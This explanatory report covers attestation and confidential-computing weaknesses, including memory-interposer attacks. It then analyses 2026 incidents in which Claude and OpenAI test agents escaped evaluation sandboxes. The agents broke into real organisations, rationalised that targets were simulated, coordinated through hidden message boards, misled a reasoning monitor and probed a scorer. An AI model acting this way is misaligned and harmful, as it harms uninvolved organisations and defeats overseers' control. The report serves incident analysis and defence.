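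To prevent attackers from singling out a user, Apple removes identifying details from the part of the request that its routing equipment can read. Requests also go through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address. An attacker who controlled some of the servers could read some people's requests but could not choose whose. For example, if the attacker controlled one server in 1,000 and each request went to a random server, someone who sent 300 requests would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of sending at least one to the attacker's server.

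Researchers can download every production release as compiled programs, along with some of the source code. They can also run a slightly modified copy of a server on a Mac in Apple's Virtual Research Environment. Apple pays up to $1 million for the most serious flaws, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*.

The hardware is harder to check than the software. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors further checks at the data centre. But Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) note in *Mind the Gap* that third parties can't verify the hardware independently. Apple (2025) has published an audit report on the system that prepares the servers, though the report has the usual limits of such audits.

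Software can be unsafe even if its measurement is in the log. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that one of the security company's researchers used Apple's research tools to find in the program that sets up a server as it starts. An attacker who supplied the server's configuration could write files with full privileges and redirect data about the server's operation to an outside machine. The flawed program was part of a genuine release, so its measurement would have matched the log. But the researcher could find the flaw only because Apple had released the software, and Apple paid $150,000 for the report.

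In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors and NVIDIA graphics chips (GPUs). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says Apple still controls the software and its devices trust only releases it has approved. For any component that could leak user data, the check relies on security hardware from at least two independent companies, so a key stolen from one company should not be enough to pass it.

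Apple planned to phase in the full protections on Google Cloud over the summer. In July it began asking users' permission before sending data there (MacDailyNews, *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud*, 2026). According to a Japanese blog post, *Private Cloud Computeとは* (AIUU, 2026), outside app developers can also use Private Cloud Compute, and it is free if they meet conditions such as having fewer than 2 million downloads. They can send requests to Apple's models but can't run their own sandboxes on Apple's servers.

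### A similar check on a rented machine

A developer that wants to run its own software can rent a machine with confidential computing. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's software can't read it, and signs reports of what the virtual machine has loaded. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older technology, SGX, protects parts of a program. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that these technologies separate three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

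*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Google Cloud's service protects data on both kinds of chip that an AI model needs. Intel TDX protects it on the processor, and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs protect it while the model runs. Apple uses the same technologies for its servers at Google, but a developer who rents the technologies from Google Cloud has to do much more of the checking.

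| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | A confidential machine on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the software | Apple | The developer |
| Who checks the measurement | The user's device, automatically | The developer, who has to set up the check |
| Public log of releases | Yes | Only if the developer keeps one |
| Google's software beneath the virtual machine | Open to inspection on the servers Apple uses | Mostly taken on trust |
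| Can the operator single out a customer? | Apple designed the system to prevent this | Yes, because Google knows who rents each machine |

To set up the check, the developer has to know the correct measurement in advance. Confidential machines typically build it up one component at a time:

new value = hash(old value + hash of the next component)

Each value depends on everything loaded before it, so malicious software that loads late can't erase the record that it was loaded. But a harmless update also changes the value, and the developer then has to calculate the new one and configure the harness to accept it.

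The GPU produces its own signed report, and the developer has to make sure that both reports come from the same machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) passed off a report from another computer's NVIDIA GPU as one from their own machine, and ran AI software with no protection.

### The invoice agent in an attested sandbox

Suppose Penbox moves its sandboxes to machines like these. It publishes an image, a file containing the operating system, the sandbox software and the egress rules. The image's measurement begins with 7f3a. The developer of the invoice agent reads the rules and sees they permit connections only to the payment service.

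Before each job, the harness sends the sandbox a new random number. The machine returns a signed report containing its measurement, that number and a public key. The harness checks the signature and confirms that the number is the one it just sent, which stops Penbox from reusing an old report. It then compares the measurement with the one Penbox published. If they match, it uses the public key to encrypt the invoice so that only that sandbox can read it.

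| What goes wrong | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Penbox installs a version that keeps a copy of every invoice | Yes, because the measurement changes |
| The published egress rules contain a mistake | No, because the measurement still matches |
| Someone loosens egress rules kept in a settings file outside the image | Only if the measurement includes that file |
| A hidden line in an invoice fools the model | No, because the software hasn't changed |
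| Thieves break into a separate system where Penbox stores customers' logs | No, because the check doesn't cover that system |

A correct measurement confirms which software is running, but it doesn't show that the software is secure. In 2025, an attestation could have confirmed that Amazon's Sandbox mode was running exactly the software Amazon intended, even though that software let data out through DNS lookups.

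Attestation keeps the results of a careful review useful for longer. Once someone has tested the egress rules in an image, the harness can confirm before every job that the image still has the same rules.

Attestation can also confirm which model is running, if the measurement covers the model's weights. Tests for model substitution can only estimate this from the model's replies. A developer can include the weights of an open model such as Llama in the measurement, but for Claude or GPT, the company that runs the model would have to offer attestation itself.

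### TEE.fail, Battering RAM and a 2026 successor

Attestation works only if nobody can extract the secret key from the chip. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues announced that they had extracted one from an Intel server with all its security updates. Anyone with such a key can sign a report claiming that any computer is running any software. If Penbox had one, it could run a version that copies invoices and still send the harness a report beginning with 7f3a.

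Their attack, TEE.fail, uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory. So does Battering RAM, which researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had announced a few weeks earlier. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks largely to one weakness in these processors' memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. In TEE.fail, the attacker looks for repeated encrypted text to work out secrets. Battering RAM instead makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory, which gives the attacker access to protected data.

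Before TEE.fail, a published estimate put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. The table, which includes the September 2026 attack DDRop, shows how far the cost has fallen.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost | Hardware affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited access to the server's motherboard | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory |
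| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the server's software | About $159 in parts | The same as TEE.fail |

Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this kind, including Battering RAM, are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

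The companies' position is reasonable for a guarded data centre that outsiders can't easily enter. But cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from the cloud company itself, whose technicians can open the servers. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes of attack. In practice, the technology protects customers much better against an administrator working through software than against a technician with physical access to the server.

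DDRop uses an interposer that discards data on the way to memory, so the processor goes on using old values as if they were current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues used this on Intel TDX in *DDRop* (2026) to make a virtual machine with a backdoor pass attestation as a trusted one. Intel's optional, stronger memory protection mode did not prevent the forgery. Earlier attacks on DDR5 had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop runs at full speed, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

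*Mior* (2026) and *SKYFALL* describe ways to get data out of AMD's confidential machines by controlling only the server's software, without physical access.

*Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware, October 2026) reported that Intel plans to drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX. The change won't stop TEE.fail or DDRop, because both work on TDX.

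Private Cloud Compute also uses TDX on its Google servers, though not on the servers with Apple's own chips. DDRop requires control of the software beneath the virtual machine, and Apple includes that software in its checks. An attacker would therefore probably have to defeat Google's security chip as well as Intel's protection. Apple assumed from the start that someone might tamper with a server, which is one reason it makes users hard to single out. A developer who rents an ordinary confidential machine doesn't get that protection, because anyone inside the cloud company who knows which machine is the developer's can target it.

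### Who still has to be trusted

After a successful check, the developer still relies on the chip makers to protect their keys and on the data centre's operator to keep interposers out. A normal attestation report doesn't show which data centre the machine is in, so someone could put a genuine Intel server in a garage, tamper with it, and produce a valid report.

Since TEE.fail, users of confidential computing have started to check the server's location too. Under Intel's scheme, each server creates an identity when the cloud company installs it, and the company signs a statement that this identity belongs to its fleet. Attestation reports include the identity, so a customer can check it against the company's statement. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) uses Google Cloud to test a more thorough method that also checks the software beneath the virtual machine.

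Both methods depend on the cloud company's records. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest operator could remove an approved server from the building, and that under Intel's scheme the server would keep passing the check until the signed statement expired or the company updated its records. Location checks are still worthwhile for a developer who rents from a small or unfamiliar host, but they don't protect against a technician who works in the right building.

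The connection to the server can also be a weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a customer's software could verify a genuine server and still encrypt its data for an attacker's machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's private AI system for WhatsApp was among the affected systems.

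Apple also writes the iPhone software that checks its servers, so users rely on Apple for the check. Researchers can inspect the phone's software too, which makes it harder for Apple to weaken the check unnoticed.

### What adoption costs

Much of the difficulty is in running the service. Apple gave up general-purpose logging and remote shells, and only data it has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a server. A company that did the same would have more trouble finding faults like those that made Claude's replies worse in 2025, and spotting customers who misuse the model. Publishing every release also takes work, and many companies regard their server software as a trade secret.

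Sandbox companies can't copy Apple's design completely. Apple's servers run only code that Apple has signed in advance, whereas an agent's sandbox has to run code that a model has just written. Attestation can cover the sandbox's isolation and egress rules but not the programs that run inside it.

Xie and colleagues found with their protected gateway that the check doesn't have to be slow, though the effect on a large model on a GPU could be different. For a small developer, the bigger expense is probably staff time. Someone has to calculate the correct measurement for every update and check both chips' reports. They also have to decide what the agent does when a check fails, because attestation gives no protection if the agent carries on anyway.

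The work makes the most sense for a developer handling data that the provider's staff must not see, such as medical records or payroll. If the main worry is that an invoice will fool the agent, limiting whom the agent can pay is a better use of the same effort.

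## The Anthropic and Irregular test environment that was connected to the internet

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well the model can break into computer systems. It relies on a security company called Irregular to build and run some of the test environments. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that some of these environments were connected to the internet, which neither company had known. Claude models had used the connection to break into real organisations' systems in four separate incidents.

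### Why the tests run without the usual safeguards

Anthropic uses hacking tests to decide which safeguards a new model needs. It hires outside evaluators to get more varied scenarios than it could build alone and an assessment that doesn't come from the model's maker. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, an evaluation usually involves running thousands of simulations on several models within two or three days.

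All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag challenges. In these tests, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve secret information, called the flag.

The Claude models that Anthropic releases to the public come with classifiers that block this kind of hacking. Anthropic switches them off for the tests because otherwise the results would mostly show that the classifiers work. The tested models kept their safety training. When Anthropic later ran three of its classifiers on transcripts of the incidents, the instructions alone triggered each one within the first 7,000 tokens. Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), acknowledges that testing without safeguards is safe only if the environment keeps the model contained.

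### How the connection stayed open

Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and gives no details. Irregular says it sometimes gives models controlled internet access on purpose because real attackers have it, so its engineers may not have seen an open connection as a mistake.

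The prompt and the network setting contradicted each other, and nobody compared them. The Coalition for Secure AI's rule of one accountable party would be hard to apply here because Irregular was responsible for the network, Anthropic for the prompt, and both for making sure that the two agreed.

Irregular made a separate mistake in one scenario by giving the fictional target a name that matched a real domain. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complains in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that the company offers three different explanations: its check failed, the domain was obscure, and new domains can appear after a test is designed. Irregular plans to recheck names before each run, which Woodward says would directly address only the last of these. But the matching name would have been harmless on a sealed network,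 and three of the four incidents did not depend on it.

### What happened to the outside organisations

| Model | Runs | What it did outside the test | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took administrator control of an organisation's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into the company whose name matched the fictional target, copied user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
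| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It recognised that the company was real |

Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. In July, Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 runs had done the most serious harm because they reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic first mentioned the deleted account in its second report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

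Mythos 5's package ran on 15 outside systems before PyPI's automated security removed it, less than an hour after it appeared. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the database.

PyPI caught the package, but Anthropic discovered the break-ins. Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day, found three incidents the next day, and told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. It went public on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

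In January, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an organisation's machine. Anthropic found this out only in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigation.

### How Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found the first three incidents by having AI agents search 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts, including the one from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from hacking tests, other tests, training and additional sources.

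The search had two stages. The first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. According to Anthropic, the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring, but finding four known cases is a weak test of the search. A method that catches only 80% of such incidents would find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search.

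Irregular stresses that the incidents were rare, occurring in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. But this isn't very comforting, because evaluators run so many simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a company that ran 10,000 simulations would have about a 63% chance of at least one incident.

### The same evaluator at Meta and OpenAI

The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another organisation's service. Irregular's spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026).

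OpenAI also reported a case, separate from the escape it disclosed in July. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that a fictional target's name matched a real domain and that a model in Irregular's environment attacked the real website.

Three competing AI companies relied on the same evaluator, so one fault affected all of them. No single customer could have seen how far this common-cause failure extended. Irregular says that models from several customers attacked the same domain. Opus 4.7 found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com" in the real company's system, and Anthropic suspects that other AI models had left them there.

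Irregular says the later disclosures all came from a single scenario. That may be true of Meta's and OpenAI's cases, but Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios. Irregular has not published a total. The Record also criticises Irregular for not saying whether it notified the affected organisations, although the post now says Irregular made sure they were notified.

Politicians have mostly directed their questions at the AI companies. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asks about the company's sandboxing, its detection of unusual activity and its process for approving reduced safeguards. Questioning Meta seems fair even though Irregular ran the environment, because Meta chose the evaluator and supplied a model that could carry out attacks.

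### Anthropic's July and September explanations

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were mainly an operational failure. The prompt had told the models they had no internet access, so they assumed, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped when it realised its target was real.

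By September, Anthropic also blamed two faults in the models, though it still considered the open connection the immediate cause. The faults were biased reasoning, meaning the models read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning they were willing to do harm to finish the task. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July based on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

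The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

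Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged 88% of the time that its target might be real, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the plan only when Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

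Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of attempts in which the model acted against the site from 69% to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero.

The internal research model's decision to stop now looks less encouraging, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰). But Anthropic notes that the model's decisions may not be independent, in which case it might have continued indefinitely.

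Anthropic's interpretability tools, which look for concepts in a model's internal activity, gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive. The replays are better evidence because they measure what the model does, though they start from a transcript in which it has already gone wrong.

The September explanation is more convincing than the one from July. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also counts against a purely operational explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model still went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

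Anthropic's training decisions may have contributed. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version trained without those tasks, partly because employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

### Do newer models behave better?

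Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. In one set, the only solution to the challenge was outside the permitted systems. The other set used ordinary software and data tasks that a model could not finish without testing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking challenge | Tried to leave its sandbox in ordinary work |
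|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included planting malicious software, deceiving a person and breaking into another organisation's system. The newer models clearly did better than Mythos 5, but their rate of about one in three is still high.

These percentages don't predict how often the models would do harm in normal use, because another AI model ran the tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't know how often such impossible tasks come up in practice. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, and they were right. That makes their behaviour less worrying, but a model that permits itself to do harm whenever it thinks it is in a simulation is dangerous if it can't reliably tell simulations from reality, as Mythos 5 couldn't during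 the incident.

In the original tests, Anthropic had turned off the classifiers, set no limits on where the models could look for the flag, and had no live monitor that stepped in. When the network boundary also failed, the only safeguard left was the model's judgement. That judgement ended only one of the seven runs, after the model had already broken into a real company. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented the command from working.

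### What METR has published

Nearly everything public about the models' behaviour comes from Anthropic, which trained them. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check its account of the most worrying run. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period.

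METR does not appear to have published its findings from the incident investigation by late November 2026. The list of updates on its website included no such report on 23 November, although the list omits some of METR's other work. In October, METR published a separate review of Anthropic's risk report, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), which relied only on the risk report.

Anthropic has since given a METR team much wider access, as *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October. A Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), quotes Anthropic as saying that it can't veto what the team publishes but can require redactions in a few set categories. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the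 evidence that METR had found most informative. A report on the incidents might have similar gaps.

### The practices Anthropic now asks of partners

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these practices.

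| Practice | What the partner should do | Incidents it might have prevented or cut short |
|---|---|---|
| Verified isolation | Block internet access by default, allow contact only with the model's API, and check this before every evaluation | All four |
| Solvable tasks | Confirm beforehand that the model can complete the challenge | Possibly Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 |
| Stated scope | List the permitted targets, actions and network limits in the prompt | Most clearly Opus 4.7 |
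| Live monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end any run that goes out of scope | All four |

Isolation is the most important practice because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Before testing starts, partners also have to let the model try to break out of the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. They should monitor traffic from outside the sandbox, because BeyondTrust's test of Amazon's sandbox appeared from the inside to have failed even though data was getting out.

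In two of the incidents, the task became impossible partway through, so checking beforehand that it was solvable would not have helped. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. Giving the models a working way to give up might have helped more. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for reporting a broken task without penalty, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target.

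Anthropic wants the scope written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. A claim can be false, as it was here, and then give the model a reason to treat real websites as fake. An instruction still applies if someone leaves the connection open. But a model may not keep following it through a long run. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Its original run lasted more than 1,800 actions, so a single line at the start may not be enough.

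Irregular points out that live monitoring is difficult in hacking tests because ordinary monitors also flag the attacks the model is supposed to carry out. Anthropic's classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript they checked. In a sealed test, however, any connection to a public address shows that something is wrong, so a monitor can flag it without having to classify the attack as legitimate or not.

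A monitor that reads the model's reasoning can also be misled by it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's argument that the internet was simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. This is another common-cause failure, since the model and the monitor meant to check it both accepted the same bad argument. Hiding the reasoning isn't a complete solution, because the monitor caught the internal research model only through what that model wrote about the harm. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would have caught all three incidents Anthropic tested. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, catch this behaviour reliably, but it built them after it knew about the first three incidents.

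Some tests need the internet, so partners can't rely on isolation for those. For unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

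## The 2026 incident involving OpenAI, JFrog, Modal and Hugging Face

The escape that led Anthropic to check its own tests began in an environment that OpenAI ran itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through software written by JFrog, then used a program that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open to anyone. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

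### Who ran each part

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can write working attacks on known software flaws. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the models as agents in containers without direct internet access and turned off the safeguards that would have blocked hacking. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

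The agents still needed to install software packages. They did this through Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from public registries and stores copies. OpenAI hosted its own instance of Artifactory, which was meant to be a controlled opening in the sandbox because it could reach the internet and the containers could not.

The agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to make it send requests for them. Once online, one agent took over an application on Modal and used it as a base. Others stored data at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, in a user's account whose login details were already public. Using other exposed logins and flaws in Hugging Face's own software, the agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging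 Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected to the test.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found each other by leaving messages in Artifactory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, 700 of which joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce the test answers, which early accounts said they wanted to steal. They also found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because the agents believed it would check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

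### Who knew what, and when

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents leave messages in Artifactory and, by 26 May, use it to reach the internet | A team at OpenAI notices some of this in late May |
| 26–27 June | Agents take administrator control of Artifactory; a monitoring tool detects them scanning the research network | OpenAI's on-call staff trace the scanning to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the test can continue |
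| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers the takeover of Artifactory | OpenAI's incident responders |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in Artifactory | OpenAI and JFrog |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes hacking tests with a rebuilt Artifactory | OpenAI |
| 8–9 July | Agents get back online and take over the application on Modal | Apparently no company |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detects an intruder it can't identify |
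| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not the source |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Neither company makes the connection |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity involving Artifactory | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and make the link | Both companies |
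| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI had two chances to understand the problem before the tests resumed. Its on-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the 5 July compromise did not know the board existed or why it mattered. They therefore treated the problem as a security flaw in one program, when it involved a group of cooperating agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

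### Why Hugging Face announced the breach first

Hugging Face's signal was easier to interpret than OpenAI's, because an outsider running code on its production servers was clearly an attack, whoever was behind it. OpenAI was monitoring a hacking test, where it expected to see signs of hacking.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's alert system, which uses language models to sort real signals from noise, detected the intrusion. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. Hugging Face announced the breach without knowing who had caused it. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, reports that Hugging Face had told the FBI about the breach before OpenAI came forward.

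Attribution was harder because the agents worked through other people's accounts and machines. Hugging Face saw traffic from the application on Modal, while OpenAI saw requests passing through its package service. OpenAI also had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token was "arguably unauthorized".

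On 19 July, after the agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own systems, a monitoring tool detected unusual requests involving Artifactory's credentials. Even this alert was not about Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out what they had done.

OpenAI's responders then searched the Organization 1 account and found Hugging Face credentials in it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the breach. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the Organization 1 account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory.

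OpenAI and Hugging Face each had evidence that the other needed. When they spoke on 17 July, OpenAI was asking as a customer worried about its data and had no reason to offer its own logs. Hugging Face may not have found the Artifactory address by then, or may not have recognised it as OpenAI's. The break-in was already over, but Hugging Face might have saved three days by privately sending a list of suspicious addresses and accounts to any large customer that asked.

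Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked much of the work because the logs were full of attack code. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, which also avoided sending its stolen credentials to another company. A company that relies on hosted models for incident response should test them on old attack logs before an incident.

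### JFrog's software on OpenAI's machines

JFrog was responsible for the flaws in Artifactory and for fixing them, while OpenAI was responsible for installing the fixes, setting the credentials and deciding how much of its sandbox's security should depend on Artifactory.

OpenAI gave many agents the same Artifactory credential, and they used it to write the first messages without exploiting any flaw. According to METR and Redwood Research, Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to hide one user's activity from another. OpenAI was relying on it to keep agents apart, though JFrog had apparently never promised that it would.

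noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* reports that JFrog fixed nine flaws on 27 July and credited eight of them to OpenAI's researchers. That was three weeks after OpenAI's first report. Three weeks is quick for the software industry, where researchers commonly give a company 90 days before they publish a flaw. But the agents were back on the internet less than two days after OpenAI brought the rebuilt Artifactory online.

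JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) claims that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but does not say which event it counts as the first. The claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's dates. Agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet on 26 May and took control of it on 26 June. OpenAI blocked the route it knew about on 5 and 6 July, and the agents then exploited other flaws between 8 and 13 July.

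JFrog also points out that it patches its cloud service itself, while customers who host their own copies have to install updates. This is an advantage of the cloud service, but it would not have helped much here because the flaw had not been reported, so there was no fix to install. The cloud service might even have been worse if the agents had taken over a system shared with other customers.

### What Modal's statement covers

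Modal says that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way", and the published evidence supports this. The customer's application let anyone on the internet run code in a Modal sandbox without logging in. The agents gained full control inside the customer's container but did not get out of it, and Modal says they affected no other customer's work. OpenAI's report gives the same account, and Hugging Face amended its timeline to match.

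Modal's isolation separates compute, which protects only Modal's machines and customers. Only a network boundary could have protected Hugging Face from code in that container. Modal's *Networking and security* explains that by default a sandbox accepts no incoming connections but can connect to any public address. Blocking incoming connections protects the customer, and allowing outgoing ones is convenient, but someone else who takes over the sandbox can use it to attack any system with a public address.

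The agents used that outgoing access to send requests to other services through the container and to publish results from it. On 12 July they used stolen credentials to connect the container to Hugging Face's private company network, which let them download source code that outsiders couldn't normally reach. All of this could have happened without any failure in Modal's isolation.

Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, also told Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026) that the customer's code had a vulnerability. The customer was careless, since Modal never makes a sandbox public by default and offers controls for logins and outgoing traffic. The customer has not been publicly identified. A source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the application was tied to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym, but Modal declined to comment. Dubach notes in *The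 OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its attribution to third parties on 30 July.

### What a provider owes people who are not its customers

The frameworks from the Coalition for Secure AI and the Cloud Security Alliance assign duties to the companies that build, supply and use an AI system. In this incident, Hugging Face was not a party to Modal's arrangement with its customer, so it could not negotiate with Modal, read an audit report before choosing Modal, or change the sandbox's settings.

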